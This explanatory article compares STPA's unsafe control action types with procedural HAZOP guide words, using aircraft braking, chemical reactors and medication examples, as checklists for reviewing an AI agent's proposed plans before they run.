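# Unsafe Control Action Types and Procedural HAZOP Guide Words: Comparing Two Checklists for Reviewing Planned Actions

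## What are the two methods, and why compare their checklists?

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for ways a system could cause harm, and both methods rely on a short checklist. An analyst using STPA takes an action that a person or program can order and considers four possibilities: the action does not happen, it happens when it shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. A HAZOP team works from a set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and in a variant called procedural HAZOP, the team applies similar words to each step of a written procedure. HAZOP comes from British chemical plants of the 1960s, and STPA grew out of an American computer scientist's frustration with the safety engineering of around 2000. Their lists look much alike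 despite these different origins, which raises a practical question for anyone who has to check what an AI agent proposes to do before it does it.

### Hazard analysis, with a bottle of antibiotic

A hazard analysis is an organised search for ways things could go wrong, done early enough to change the design or plan. In their STPA handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is something people want to avoid, such as a death or injury, damaged property, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and on where people live. Engineers can't control the wind, so they work on controlling the release.

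A smaller example is a parent giving a child an antibiotic, one teaspoon every eight hours for a week. The parent could forget the evening dose, pour a tablespoon, give the afternoon dose late and leave too short a gap before the next one, or stop on day three because the fever has gone. The other parent, not knowing that the child has already had the medicine, could give it again. Most of these errors usually do no harm. In a hazard analysis, an analyst would go through them one by one, work out which could hurt this child and how each might happen, and then recommend measures such as a syringe marked at the right volume or a chart on the fridge that both parents tick. Engineers call these measures safeguards because they make a departure from the plan less likely or limit its consequences. In HAZOP, the departure is called a deviation.

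The forgotten dose is an error of omission, a failure to do something the plan calls for. The tablespoon and the double dose are errors of commission, in which somebody did the thing wrongly or did something extra. Specialists in human reliability have used this distinction for decades. Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* has separate tables of error probabilities for the two types, so an operator working through a sequence of valves has one probability of missing a valve and another of setting it wrongly. Its example of a skipped step is a maintenance technician who takes a phone call partway through a procedure and then resumes at the wrong place.

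Omission is probably more common than commission. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, divides an action into four stages: forming the plan, holding the intention in memory until the time comes, carrying it out, and checking on progress. Because a step can drop out at any stage, he expects omissions to be the most frequent type of error, and he reports that they are. Omission is easier to cover in a checklist, though, because a step can fail to happen in only one way but can be done badly in almost endless ways. Vatn (2021) names a few types of commission, such as acts done in the wrong sequence, at the wrong time or without the required precision. The STPA list and the HAZOP guide words look like more developed attempts to do this, with about one entry for omission and most of the rest dividing commission into categories narrow enough to search.

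Hollnagel (2000), in *Looking for errors of omission and commission*, argued that dividing errors into omissions and commissions is insufficient for analysing human reliability, partly because the division does not separate what an observer sees from what caused it, and partly because analysts can sort the same event in more than one way. If the parent gives the eight o'clock dose at midnight, that could be an omission at eight, a commission at midnight or, more sensibly, a dose at the wrong time, and nothing in the event itself determines which. Anyone who tries to pair off the entries of two checklists will have the same problem.

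Reason also distinguishes slips and lapses from mistakes, and this distinction matters more for reviewing plans. In a slip or lapse, a person intends the right action but fails to carry it out, while in a mistake, the person acts as intended but the plan is inadequate. In one of his medical examples, a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust a drug dose for a patient with kidney problems, without skipping or fumbling a step. An analyst who only compares actions with the plan will see nothing wrong, so a method that uses the written step as its standard of correctness is at a disadvantage in finding mistakes. The size of that disadvantage is less clear, as the history of HAZOP suggests.

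### HAZOP: from a phenol plant to written procedures

HAZOP began inside Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, whose managers liked to question their own decisions using a technique called critical examination. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, credits the production manager Ken Gee with applying it to the design of a new phenol plant. Kletz, the ICI safety adviser often mistaken for the inventor, was by his own account too busy running existing plants to take much interest, and became an advocate later. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations in the process and their consequences. They found many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen.

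Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, date the start of HAZOP to 1963. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, prefers 1964 and names Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell as the real instigators, since they led the first trial of the complete method, on a boiler plant in 1968. According to Crawley, the motive was that ICI was scaling up its plants fast and some of them went badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of its first start-up.

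HAZOP spread beyond ICI in 1974, when the Institution of Chemical Engineers began to offer courses with ICI tutors. The explosion at the Nypro works in Flixborough, the worst chemical accident in British history, had just happened, and the first course filled up. A published guide followed in 1977, and by the end of the decade offshore oil and gas companies had adopted the method. Haugen and Rausand now list four types: process HAZOP for plant, human HAZOP focused on people's errors, procedure HAZOP for sequences of operations, and software HAZOP for errors in program development.

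HAZOP needed some adjustment for procedures. A large continuous plant runs in a steady state, so a team can ask what happens if the flow in a pipe rises or falls. A batch process is a sequence of actions by people or machines. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s often treated the two alike and so missed possible outcomes, when they should have examined each step of a batch as a separate action with its own guide words. Still, HAZOP's origins made the move to procedures easier. Lihou (1990) traces it to a version of critical examination built on the keywords "What? How? When? Where?" Critical examination was part of method study, the practice of analysing how people do a job, and its questions suit a list of instructions at least as well as a pipe.

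The third edition of the British guide to HAZOP, co-written by Crawley and published in 2015, followed a fatal accident on a batch process where a written procedure governed the rate and order of the chemical additions. The edition included a HAZOP of a procedure, and Crawley reports its unexpected conclusion that the original procedure was itself dangerous. So a HAZOP team can find a bad plan as well as bad execution, though the method doesn't guarantee it.

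### STPA: accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) recalls that she began working on safety after an engineer from Hughes Aircraft called her, in her first week in a computer science department, about "software safety" on a torpedo project. Around 2000, after some twenty years of watching engineers apply the established safety techniques to systems full of software, she grew discouraged because their diligent analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the techniques were based on a faulty assumption, that accidents happen because components fail.

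The loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft shows what she had in mind. According to Leveson and Thomas, the lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors in the landing legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced a false signal. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The sensors, engines and software all worked as specified, so an analyst who asked how each part might break would have been unlikely to find the problem.

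Leveson's alternative, a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. For example, air traffic controllers instruct aircraft and watch where they go to keep them apart. Accidents come from inadequate control, which can involve broken parts or a sound program acting on wrong information about where the ground is. STPA is the hazard analysis based on this theory, and the 2018 handbook divides it into four steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of control loops, look for control actions that could lead to a hazard, and then work out why those actions might occur or why a safe action might not take effect. They use the checklist of four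 types in the third step. Leveson's 2011 book had already set out the checklist, using the example of a simple interlock that must cut the power when someone opens a door.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, class HAZOP among the methods that treat an accident as a chain of events, with deviations in place of failures. They report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, and they support this by citing presentations at their own university's workshops. Their claim concerns whole analyses, with control diagrams and causal scenarios. A reviewer who borrows only STPA's four-entry list may not get the same results, so the two checklists are still worth comparing.

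### An agent plan as the thing under review

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model connected to other software, that carries out a task by acting on its own, such as by running commands, editing files, moving records or sending messages. Many agents can first write an agent plan, a list of proposed actions that someone can read before the agent takes any of them. A plan for moving a customer database to a new server might be to copy the data, check the copy, switch the website to the copy, and delete the original.

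A list like that is a written procedure, so a procedural HAZOP can be used to review it. It is also a series of control actions, with the agent as controller and the database and website as the things it controls, so STPA can be used too. The reviewer might be a person who must approve the plan or a second program, perhaps another language model. Either could go through the list with a checklist, asking what happens if the agent deletes the original before checking the copy, if the copying stops halfway, or if customers keep placing orders on the old server while the data moves. The reviewer then approves the plan, sends it back, or asks for a safeguard, such as keeping the original for a month.

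Adding questions to a review has drawbacks. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can overtake a HAZOP team in under five minutes, and a person who approves agent plans all day is unlikely to do better. A program doesn't tire in that way, but it can raise more false alarms with each added question, and Reason notes that false alarms badly erode operators' trust in a warning system. So a second pass over the same plan with the other list is worthwhile only if it finds something new.

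A remark by Crawley about HAZOP on its own gives a way to think about this. Teams find some problems twice, under different guide words, and others only once. He suggests treating each look as a trial with a chance S of success and F of failure, where S + F = 1, so that two looks give

S² + 2FS + F² = 1.

The last term, F², is the chance that both passes miss a problem. He gives no numbers, but suppose that one pass misses a fifth of the problems. Two passes would then miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the second pass would catch 16 of the 20 problems in every hundred that the first missed. This large gain depends entirely on the two passes failing independently, which they may well not do. One of Crawley's own failures concerns a drain valve with a spring so stiff that no oil could get out. The symbol on the drawing didn't show the type of valve, so a team could have tried any number of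 prompts on the drawing and still learned nothing about the spring. Agent plans leave things out too, and both checklists may miss a problem that lies in something the plan doesn't mention.

Whether the second list is worth using depends on how the two lists overlap. They may be redundant, with different wordings of the same few questions, in which case a reviewer should pick one and put the extra effort elsewhere. One may contain the other. Leveson and Thomas would expect STPA to be the larger, whereas a HAZOP enthusiast could reply, with Crawley, that the method is "infinitely flexible" and that a team can always add a missing guide word. Or the lists may be complementary, each helping reviewers find problems they would tend to miss with the other. Counting the problems found on a second pass isn't enough to tell which is true, because a tired reviewer who rereads a plan with the *same*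 list will probably find something new as well.

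## How does STPA apply its four types to an action?

An analyst applies the four types in the third of STPA's four steps and needs the results of the first two to do so. Leveson and Thomas use the wheel brakes of an airliner as an example through all four steps. The example works well because the same command is essential in one part of a flight and dangerous in another.

### Hazards, then a diagram of who controls what

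In step one the analysts list the losses, here deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft, and the hazards. One hazard is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas split it into narrower ones, and four of these concern the brakes:

- the aircraft slows too little after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff;
- it slows unevenly and swerves towards something;
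- it slows during a takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely stop;
- it gains too little speed during a takeoff.

They advise keeping the top-level list to about seven to ten hazards and not using the word "unsafe" in them. The hazards define "unsafe" for the rest of the analysis, so an analyst who writes "the aircraft is in an unsafe state" has no way to judge whether a brake command is unsafe.

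Step two produces the diagram, called a control structure. The flight crew is at the top, with the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer, below them and the brakes below that. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback. If the crew has armed Autobrake, a part of the BSCU, it automatically applies the brakes after a landing or an abandoned takeoff.

The analysts work out the feedback from each controller's responsibilities. The BSCU has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. To brake on landing, it needs to know that the aircraft is down, and switches that sense weight on the wheels can detect this. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the principle that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it and a model of it. Drawing the diagram can expose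 a flaw straight away, for instance two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part with no way to detect the conflict. An arrow from the crew to the BSCU means only that the crew can send a command. They may not send it when they should, and the BSCU may not carry it out.

### Six unsafe brake commands

In step three, the analyst checks each command in the diagram against the four types to find unsafe control actions (UCAs). Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that, "in a particular context and worst-case environment ...". The name is slightly misleading, since a command that is never given also counts.

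Every UCA has five parts. In "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff", the source is Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The fifth part is a link to one or more hazards, here slowing down after V1. If an obviously bad command leads to none of the listed hazards, the list from step one is probably missing a hazard.

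Leveson and Thomas give six UCAs for this one command.

| Entry | Type | What Autobrake does | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not provided | Does not brake | Landing roll, with the BSCU armed | Slows too little |
| UCA-2 | Provided | Brakes | Normal takeoff | Slows after V1; gains too little speed |
| UCA-3 | Wrong timing or order | Starts braking too late | After touchdown | Slows too little |
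| UCA-4 | Wrong duration | Stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed | Landing | Slows too little |
| UCA-5 | Provided | Brakes too weakly | Landing roll | Slows too little |
| UCA-6 | Provided | Brakes unevenly | Landing roll | Slows too little; swerves |

Half of the entries fall under "provided", which has three subtypes. The first is a command that is never safe in the given context, such as braking during a normal takeoff (UCA-2). The second is a command that is right for the context but too strong or too weak, as in UCA-5. The third is a command that acts in the wrong direction, as in UCA-6, where uneven braking turns the aircraft. The last two apply only when a command has a setting, such as how hard to brake, so they don't apply to a plain on/off switch. Leveson and Thomas count these as subtypes because they consider the four types complete.

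A type can have several entries or none, so an analyst who has found one UCA in a column shouldn't assume that the column is finished. The handbook's fuller table for Autobrake lists excessive braking as well as insufficient braking. It also covers takeoff, which someone thinking only about landings would probably miss. Braking during takeoff is a hazard while the wheels are on the runway, but just after the aircraft leaves the ground, Autobrake should lock the spinning wheels before they fold into the aircraft, because otherwise they may damage equipment. Autobrake can also lock the wheels for too long, and if they are still locked when the aircraft next touches down, the crew may lose control.

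Leveson and Thomas insist on stating the context because nobody can tell whether a brake command is unsafe without knowing what the aircraft is doing. If a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would never have built it in. The context can include the weather, the state of the aircraft or the controller, earlier commands, or a programmed setting. A common mistake is to give the result instead of the context, as in "Autobrake provides the Brake command resulting in a collision". A designer can't learn from that when Autobrake should keep the brakes off.

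The fuller table also lists nearly the same event twice. Braking during takeoff appears under "provided", and braking before the wheels have left the ground appears under wrong timing, as a wheel-locking command that came too early. This does little harm when the aim is only to find the event, but it would distort any comparison of two methods based on how many entries each produces.

### Stopping too soon, or sending "stop" too early

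The third type, wrong timing, concerns when an action starts, and the fourth, wrong duration, concerns how long it lasts. The fourth therefore applies only to actions that continue over time. Suppose Autobrake sends a continuous Brake command, and the brakes grip for as long as the command lasts. UCA-4 covers the case where Autobrake starts at the right moment after touchdown but stops a second later, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

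Now suppose that the designers use two separate commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake. Each is instantaneous, so neither can last too long or end too soon. The analyst still finds the premature release, but lists it in the table under wrong timing, because Autobrake sends Stop Brake too early.

The parent's lapse in the earlier antibiotic example can also switch types. If the control action is "give the week's course", stopping on day three is a wrong duration. If it is "give one teaspoon", the same lapse is a dozen doses not provided. The child is equally undertreated in both cases, but the type depends on how the analyst divides the work into control actions.

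### What is true, and what the controller believes

Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe actual conditions, not what the controller believes, a rule beginners often break. For example, "Autobrake provides the Brake command during a normal takeoff" is correct, but "Autobrake provides the Brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, even though it might be exactly what happened.

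The second version is flawed because it includes a cause. Autobrake might brake during takeoff because of a wrong belief about where the aircraft is, but also because of a programming error or a command from another controller. An analyst who writes the belief into the UCA has chosen one cause before looking for others, and any constraint derived from that UCA will forbid only braking that results from the belief. STPA therefore leaves causes until step four. Keeping them out of the UCA also matters because an unsafe command can look reasonable from the controller's side. For the Mars Polar Lander, the UCA has to describe a lander still in the air, whatever the software had concluded.

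### Why a safeguard does not remove an entry

Leveson and Thomas keep UCA-1, the missing Brake command, even though pilots can brake by hand through an independent system that bypasses the BSCU. That backup may fail or not be enough, so a missing command can still lead to a hazard, and nobody would deliberately design Autobrake to skip braking just because a backup exists. Ideally, analysts should also identify UCAs before anyone has chosen the safeguards, and then use the UCAs to decide which safeguards the system needs.

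The same reasoning applies to UCA-2, in which Autobrake brakes during takeoff. In the best case, this happens early in the takeoff run, and the crew notices at once and disables the BSCU. In the worst case, it happens just after V1 with a strong tailwind, and the aircraft leaves the runway. The likelihood of each case is not part of the STPA analysis.

This rule makes the list longer and puts far-fetched entries next to urgent ones. 向山 (2025), in a Japanese practitioner's note, allows an exception: the analyst may drop a UCA that is logically possible but plainly can't occur in reality, after recording the reason. That seems sensible for a reviewer with little time, but it depends on the analyst's judgment of what is plainly impossible. Leveson and Thomas report that teams on real projects often wrongly dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely when reasonable chains of causes led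 to them. Recording the reason at least lets a colleague challenge the decision.

### Turning the entries into rules, for software and for crews

Inverting each UCA gives a controller constraint, a rule about how the controller must behave. UCA-1 becomes "Autobrake must brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed", and UCA-2 becomes "Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff". UCA-3 becomes a deadline in seconds after touchdown. Leveson and Thomas leave the number blank because step three can show that a limit is needed, but engineers who know the aircraft have to set it.

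Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, offers a template for each type:

- the controller shall provide the command in a certain condition;
- it shall not provide the command in another condition;
- it shall provide the command within so many seconds of some event;
- it shall stop providing the command within so many seconds of some event.

Deadlines cover only half of each of STPA's last two types. A deadline for starting prevents an action from starting too late but not too early, and a deadline for stopping doesn't prevent it from ending too soon. For UCA-4, the analyst instead needs a rule that Autobrake must not stop braking until the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

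A controller often needs information to follow its constraints. Autobrake, for example, can follow the first two only if it can tell a landing from a takeoff, and much of step four is about how it might fail to do so.

The same procedure works for people's actions. When the braking system behaves abnormally, the crew may have to cut power to the BSCU so that the aircraft switches to its alternate braking mode. The handbook applies the four types to this "power off" command. The crew might not send it when the brakes are behaving abnormally, or might send it when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function. They might also send it too early, before Autobrake has finished, or too late for the alternate mode to help. The fourth column is empty because pressing a switch has no duration. A BSCU that stays off for too long is covered in the row for "power on",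 as a command that came late or not at all.

Thomas's templates also work with "operator" in place of "controller". The result is a draft operating procedure that specifies when the crew should cut the power, when they should leave it alone and how quickly they should act. A procedural HAZOP starts from a written procedure like this. A constraint on a crew is weaker than one on a program, because engineers can test whether software ever brakes during takeoff, while a manual only gives the pilots instructions.

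### Step four: why would it happen?

The explanations that the analysts produce in step four are loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons why a controller would produce a UCA. The controller may break down or lose power. Another controller may have given it a bad order. Its algorithm, meaning the rules by which it chooses an action, may be flawed. Or its process model, meaning its beliefs about the system it controls, may be wrong. In a program, these beliefs are the values used to choose an action. In a person, engineers usually call them a mental model.

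An algorithm can be flawed even when the software does what its designers wanted. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of the explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, where designers deliberately gave the process control software features that made the reaction harder for the operators to control. For human controllers, the algorithm includes training and written procedures. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the crew follows its operating procedures but leaves the power on after a BSCU fault warning, because the procedures don't include turning it off.

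Leveson and Thomas also note that controllers tend to assume earlier commands worked. Autobrake might not brake because it has already sent one Brake command and treats the aircraft as slowing, even though that command had no effect. The risk is greatest when no feedback shows whether a command succeeded.

A process model can be wrong because the feedback is false, late or missing, because the controller misreads or ignores it, or because the designers never provided any. The handbook works through two scenarios in which Autobrake fails to brake on landing. In one, the wheel speeds drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, and Autobrake registers the aircraft as stopped. In the other, it never receives the signal that the aircraft has touched down. The analysts then have to find the causes, because nobody can fix a missing signal without knowing why it is missing.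 The wheels might be sliding over a wet runway without turning, a filter might be delaying the wheel speeds, or a crosswind landing might produce conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.

Something similar happened to a Tupolev aircraft in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the weight-on-wheels switches didn't activate. The automatic protection therefore treated the aircraft as still in flight and kept the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, from deploying. The pilots expected them to deploy as always and called for high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. Leveson regards such confusion as the typical human error in modern systems, where operators mostly supervise automation and do the wrong thing because they have lost track of its state.

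In the older form of step four, an analyst starts from a UCA and works backwards through a diagram of many possible causes. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that finding UCAs works well but finding scenarios "feels ad-hoc", and he proposes a stricter version with four classes. In the first, the feedback correctly shows the context but the controller still acts unsafely. In the second, the feedback doesn't show the true context. In the third, the controller acts safely but the controlled process still receives the unsafe command, perhaps because another controller sent it or an old command was waiting in a queue. In the fourth, the process receives no unsafe command but behaves as if it had.

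Thomas works through the second class using the Mars Polar Lander. The UCA is that the thruster controller sends the command to disable the thrusters while the lander is in the air, so the scenario is that the touchdown signal doesn't show that the lander is in the air. He then asks how this could happen if nothing has failed. A working sensor reports touchdown when vibration passes a threshold, so the vibration must have passed that threshold during the descent. Specialists then have the narrower task of identifying what could shake the footpads in mid-air, such as the legs unfolding or the jolt of the parachute. Possible remedies include ignoring the touchdown signal until late in the descent, filtering out very brief signals and checking against the radar altimeter.

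Thomas suggests that an assessor who considered only failures might instead have calculated the chance of all the touchdown sensors failing together and been reassured by a tiny number. The example is easier than a real search because everyone now knows the answer. But Thomas reports that industry trials found serious flaws in real systems, including aircraft controls that had already passed certification, though he is describing his own procedure. He also concedes that it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

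The third and fourth classes cover what can go wrong when the controller acts correctly. Autobrake may send a timely Brake command, but the brakes don't grip because of a wiring error, low hydraulic pressure or an earlier switch to the alternate mode. Or it may send nothing during takeoff, but a faulty valve applies the brakes. None of these cases involves a UCA, so a reviewer who stopped after step three would not have looked for them. If the analysis also covers security, Leveson and Thomas ask at each point whether an adversary could cause the same fault, for example by faking a wheel speed or blocking a command.

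Thomas also applies the four types to feedback. A signal can be missing when the controller needs it, be present when it should not be, arrive too early or too late, or stop too soon or go on too long. One of his examples from real projects is feedback that goes missing when equipment starts up or resets.

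## How does procedural HAZOP apply its guide words to a step?

A procedural HAZOP team starts with a written step, such as "open the feed valve", and asks what would happen if the person carrying it out did something else. An STPA analyst starts instead with a command on a control diagram. The HAZOP team has a leader, a record-keeper, engineers, and people who do the job. *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) says a thorough review usually needs two operators, one senior and one junior. Its account of the guide words is unusually exact, but Bridges and Clark have a commercial interest in the words proving useful, because they work for Process Improvement Institute, an American consultancy that leads such reviews and trains others to lead them.

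### From a written step to a row in a worksheet

The team first splits the procedure into single actions. One written step can contain several, so Bridges and Clark tell the leader to break each step into its verbs. Contra Costa Health's *Procedures* (2024), guidance from a Californian county that regulates refineries and chemical plants, asks companies to write one action per step. Otherwise a worker may overlook an action that the writer assumed and left out.

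The team then states what each action is meant to achieve and under what conditions. Haugen and Rausand call these conditions the boundary conditions, and apply the guide words to both them and the intention. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, a team reviewing a sequence of operations has to know the state of the plant at every step, any interlocks in force (devices that block an action until some condition holds), and the condition for moving to the next step. It also needs details of any "watchdog", which raises an alarm or stops the process when a step takes too long.

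Bridges and Clark do not separately analyze steps that begin with words like "ensure", "check" or "verify", because these will come up anyway as safeguards against errors at other steps. In the antibiotic example, an instruction for the parent to look at the chart on the fridge would appear only as a safeguard against the double dose. This saves time, but the team has to remember the check when it analyzes the step that the check protects.

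Next the leader applies each guide word in turn to the step's intention to get a deviation. The recorder enters the deviation in a worksheet along with its causes, consequences, existing safeguards, recommended actions and the person responsible for each action. For example, applying "more" to "give one teaspoon" gives the deviation "the parent gives a tablespoon". The cause might be using a spoon from the kitchen drawer, and the consequence is three times the intended dose. The label on the bottle is a safeguard, and the team might recommend a marked syringe.

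Guide words are easy to confuse with deviations. A guide word such as "more" only prompts the team to look for a deviation, so a team that records "more" as its finding has not yet identified one. The international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, allows teams to study a step in a sequence, and its 2016 edition added a worked example, a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) calls the example problematic, partly because it mixes up guide words and deviations.

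Bridges and Clark also don't accept "operator error" as a cause. They want the reason behind it, such as badly labelled valves, a confusing display, or one person doing two jobs at once. Unlike STPA, HAZOP records causes in the same row as the deviation.

### The seven basic words and the timing words

HAZOP's basic vocabulary comes from its use on equipment. Haugen and Rausand give seven words, with an example of each from a process plant.

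| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention is achieved | No flow when the plant should be producing |
| More | A quantity is higher than intended | Temperature above the design value |
| Less | A quantity is lower than intended | Pressure below normal |
| As well as | Something additional happens | Other valves close at the same time |
| Part of | Only some of the intention is achieved | Only part of the system shuts down |
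| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | Flow runs backwards at shutdown |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | Liquid gets into the gas pipes |

None of the seven guide words refers directly to time, so Haugen and Rausand add "early" and "late" for an action at the wrong time, "before" and "after" for a step out of order, and "faster" and "slower" for one done at the wrong speed. Another phrase, "where else", applies to flows and transfers that could end up in the wrong place.

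They treat the choice of guide words for a procedure as flexible, and they reproduce a different list, adapted from B. Kirwan, that covers the document as well as the worker. Its prompts include "unclear", for ambiguous writing, "step in wrong place", and "wrong action", for when the procedure specifies the wrong thing. "Step omitted" covers a step that is missing or too large for the operator to manage. "Interference effects from others" covers colleagues doing something else nearby at the same time. A team using this list looks for faults in the written procedure, whereas "no", "more" and "less" mostly direct attention to how someone might depart from it.

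### The set for procedures, and a reactor with two valves

Bridges and Clark give seven guide words for procedures, plus an optional eighth, and define each for a single step. To show why order matters, they describe a reactor with a feed valve, which lets in the raw material, and a steam valve, which heats the reactor. Many companies check procedures with a job safety analysis, which looks for dangers to the worker such as burns and falls. Opening the steam valve first may be safe for the worker, but without feed the steam can overheat the reactor and set off an exothermic decomposition, a reaction in which the contents break down and release heat.

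Suppose the procedure says "open the feed valve" at step 1 and "open the steam valve" at step 2. The guide words give the following deviations from step 1.

| Guide word | Meaning for a step | Deviation from "open the feed valve" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The written procedure lacks a step or precaution that belongs before this one | Nothing tells the operator to close the reactor's drain first |
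| Skip (or No, Not, Don't) | Nobody does what the step specifies | The feed valve stays shut |
| Part of | Somebody does only a portion of it; usually for steps with two or more nearly simultaneous actions | None, unless the reactor has several feed valves |
| More | Too much, or too fast; not for simple open/close actions | Too much feed, if the valve is adjustable |
| Less | Too little, or too slowly | Too little feed, or feed that builds up slowly |
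| Out of sequence | Somebody does the step too early | The operator lets in feed before the reactor is ready |
| As well as | Something extra happens, or the operator adds an action, perhaps as a short cut | The operator opens both valves at once |
| Other than (or Reverse) | The operator uses the wrong device or material, or uses the right one in the wrong way | The operator opens the steam valve, or another reactor's feed valve |

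"Skip" leads most directly to the danger, because the feed valve stays shut while the operator moves on to step 2 and steam heats a reactor with no feed going into it. "Other than" also leads to this danger because, as Bridges and Clark point out, anyone who operates the wrong device has also failed to operate the right one. "Less" may lead to it if the feed is too small for the steam. "More" probably overfills or underheats the reactor, which HAZOP also records because it covers operating problems as well as hazards.

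"Out of sequence" doesn't catch the swapped valves at step 1, because Bridges and Clark define it as doing a step too early, and the feed valve opens too late. The team finds the swap when it applies the same words to step 2, where the steam valve opens too early. With Haugen and Rausand's "late" or "after", the team would have found it at step 1. The team should still find the swap because it goes through every step, but anyone who applied the words only to the steps that looked important might miss it. The set also has no word for an action that goes on too long or ends too soon, so the team has to consider those under "more", "less" or "part of".

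Filling in the rest of the row takes knowledge that the guide word doesn't supply. In the early 1990s, a HAZOP team reviewing skipped steps at a Phillips polyethylene plant in Texas recorded causes such as indistinct labels and an operator who thought a colleague had already done the step. Either could lead an operator to leave the feed valve shut. The safeguard might be a temperature alarm, and the team might recommend an interlock that keeps the steam off until feed is flowing. Bridges and Al-Zahrani (2019), in *Best Practices for Addressing Human Factors during PHAs/HAZOPs*, argue that a review of step deviations would probably find the valve problem and that a job safety analysis would miss it. That seems right, as long as someone on the review team knows what steam does to a reactor without feed.

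The Phillips team also found double errors. In one, an operator who had misunderstood a colleague moved the wrong reset switch and failed to move the right one. ASEMS Online lists the focus on single failures as one of HAZOP's disadvantages. Bridges and Al-Zahrani reply that no official rule has ever forbidden teams from considering two errors at once, and that such pairs are fairly common in reviews of procedures. They concede that no method of this kind finds all of them.

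### A word for the step that nobody wrote

The optional guide word "missing" is included because the other seven apply only to written steps. Bridges and Clark say it began in the early 1990s as an extra question under "skip" about whether the procedure itself lacked any steps. They define it as similar to "out of sequence", except that nobody has written the step down. Reviewers can use it to find causes such as "no written step or training to open the discharge valve before starting the pump".

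In one of their cases, operators at a plant regularly isolated, refilled and restarted a system that fed catalyst to a reactor. A HAZOP of the procedure for switching between feeders found two missing steps, one to close a drain valve and a later one to verify that it was closed. Classroom training didn't mention the valve, and training on site covered it only sometimes. With the drain open, fluid from the reactor could flow backwards into a vessel that wasn't built for the pressure. The senior operators on the team began to see that a newcomer might not recognise the rushing sound as abnormal. The team recommended rewriting the procedure, and the company eventually fitted a larger relief valve. The fault was in the instructions themselves, so the team didn't find it by asking how someone might depart from them.

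The same definitions also appear in a standard American handbook, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, whose third edition (2008) added section 9.1 on procedure-based operations. The acknowledgments credit that section to Bridges and his colleague Revonda Tew. The handbook gives the method standing, and its subcommittee included people from Dow, BP and Bayer, but it isn't a second, independent endorsement.

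### Two words instead of eight

The short form has two guide phrases, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong", which Bridges and Clark also call "omit" and "incorrect". The first covers "skip", "part of" and "missing", and the second covers everything else. They correspond to errors of omission and commission. According to Bridges and Clark, HAZOP grew out of these two questions, and its inventors at ICI later divided them into finer prompts to be more thorough. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, also told its inspectors in 1988 that an analysis of human error should cover failing to perform a task and performing it incorrectly.

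The short form gives missing steps less emphasis. Its definition of "step not performed" mentions a missing step only as one possible reason, alongside forgetting, so the team gets no separate prompt to look for one. The sample worksheet still includes one. It covers an oil refinery's procedure for a loss of cooling water, whose second step is to shut off the feed of olefins, a type of hydrocarbon, to two reactors. Three of the worksheet's rows are abridged below.

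| Guide phrase | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step not performed | Operator misses one reactor after a misunderstanding with the control room | Feed continues without cooling; possible runaway reaction | Temperature, pressure and level alarms; flow indicator | None |
| Step not performed | Operator leaves a bypass valve open because the procedure doesn't mention it | The same | The same alarms; training to check bypasses; flow indicator, probably too insensitive | None |
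| Step performed wrong | Operator closes the feed valves before stopping the pump, mainly because the steps are in the wrong order | Pump pushes against closed valves; damaged seal, leak and fire | Operators usually stop the pump first anyway | Move step 3 ahead of step 2 |

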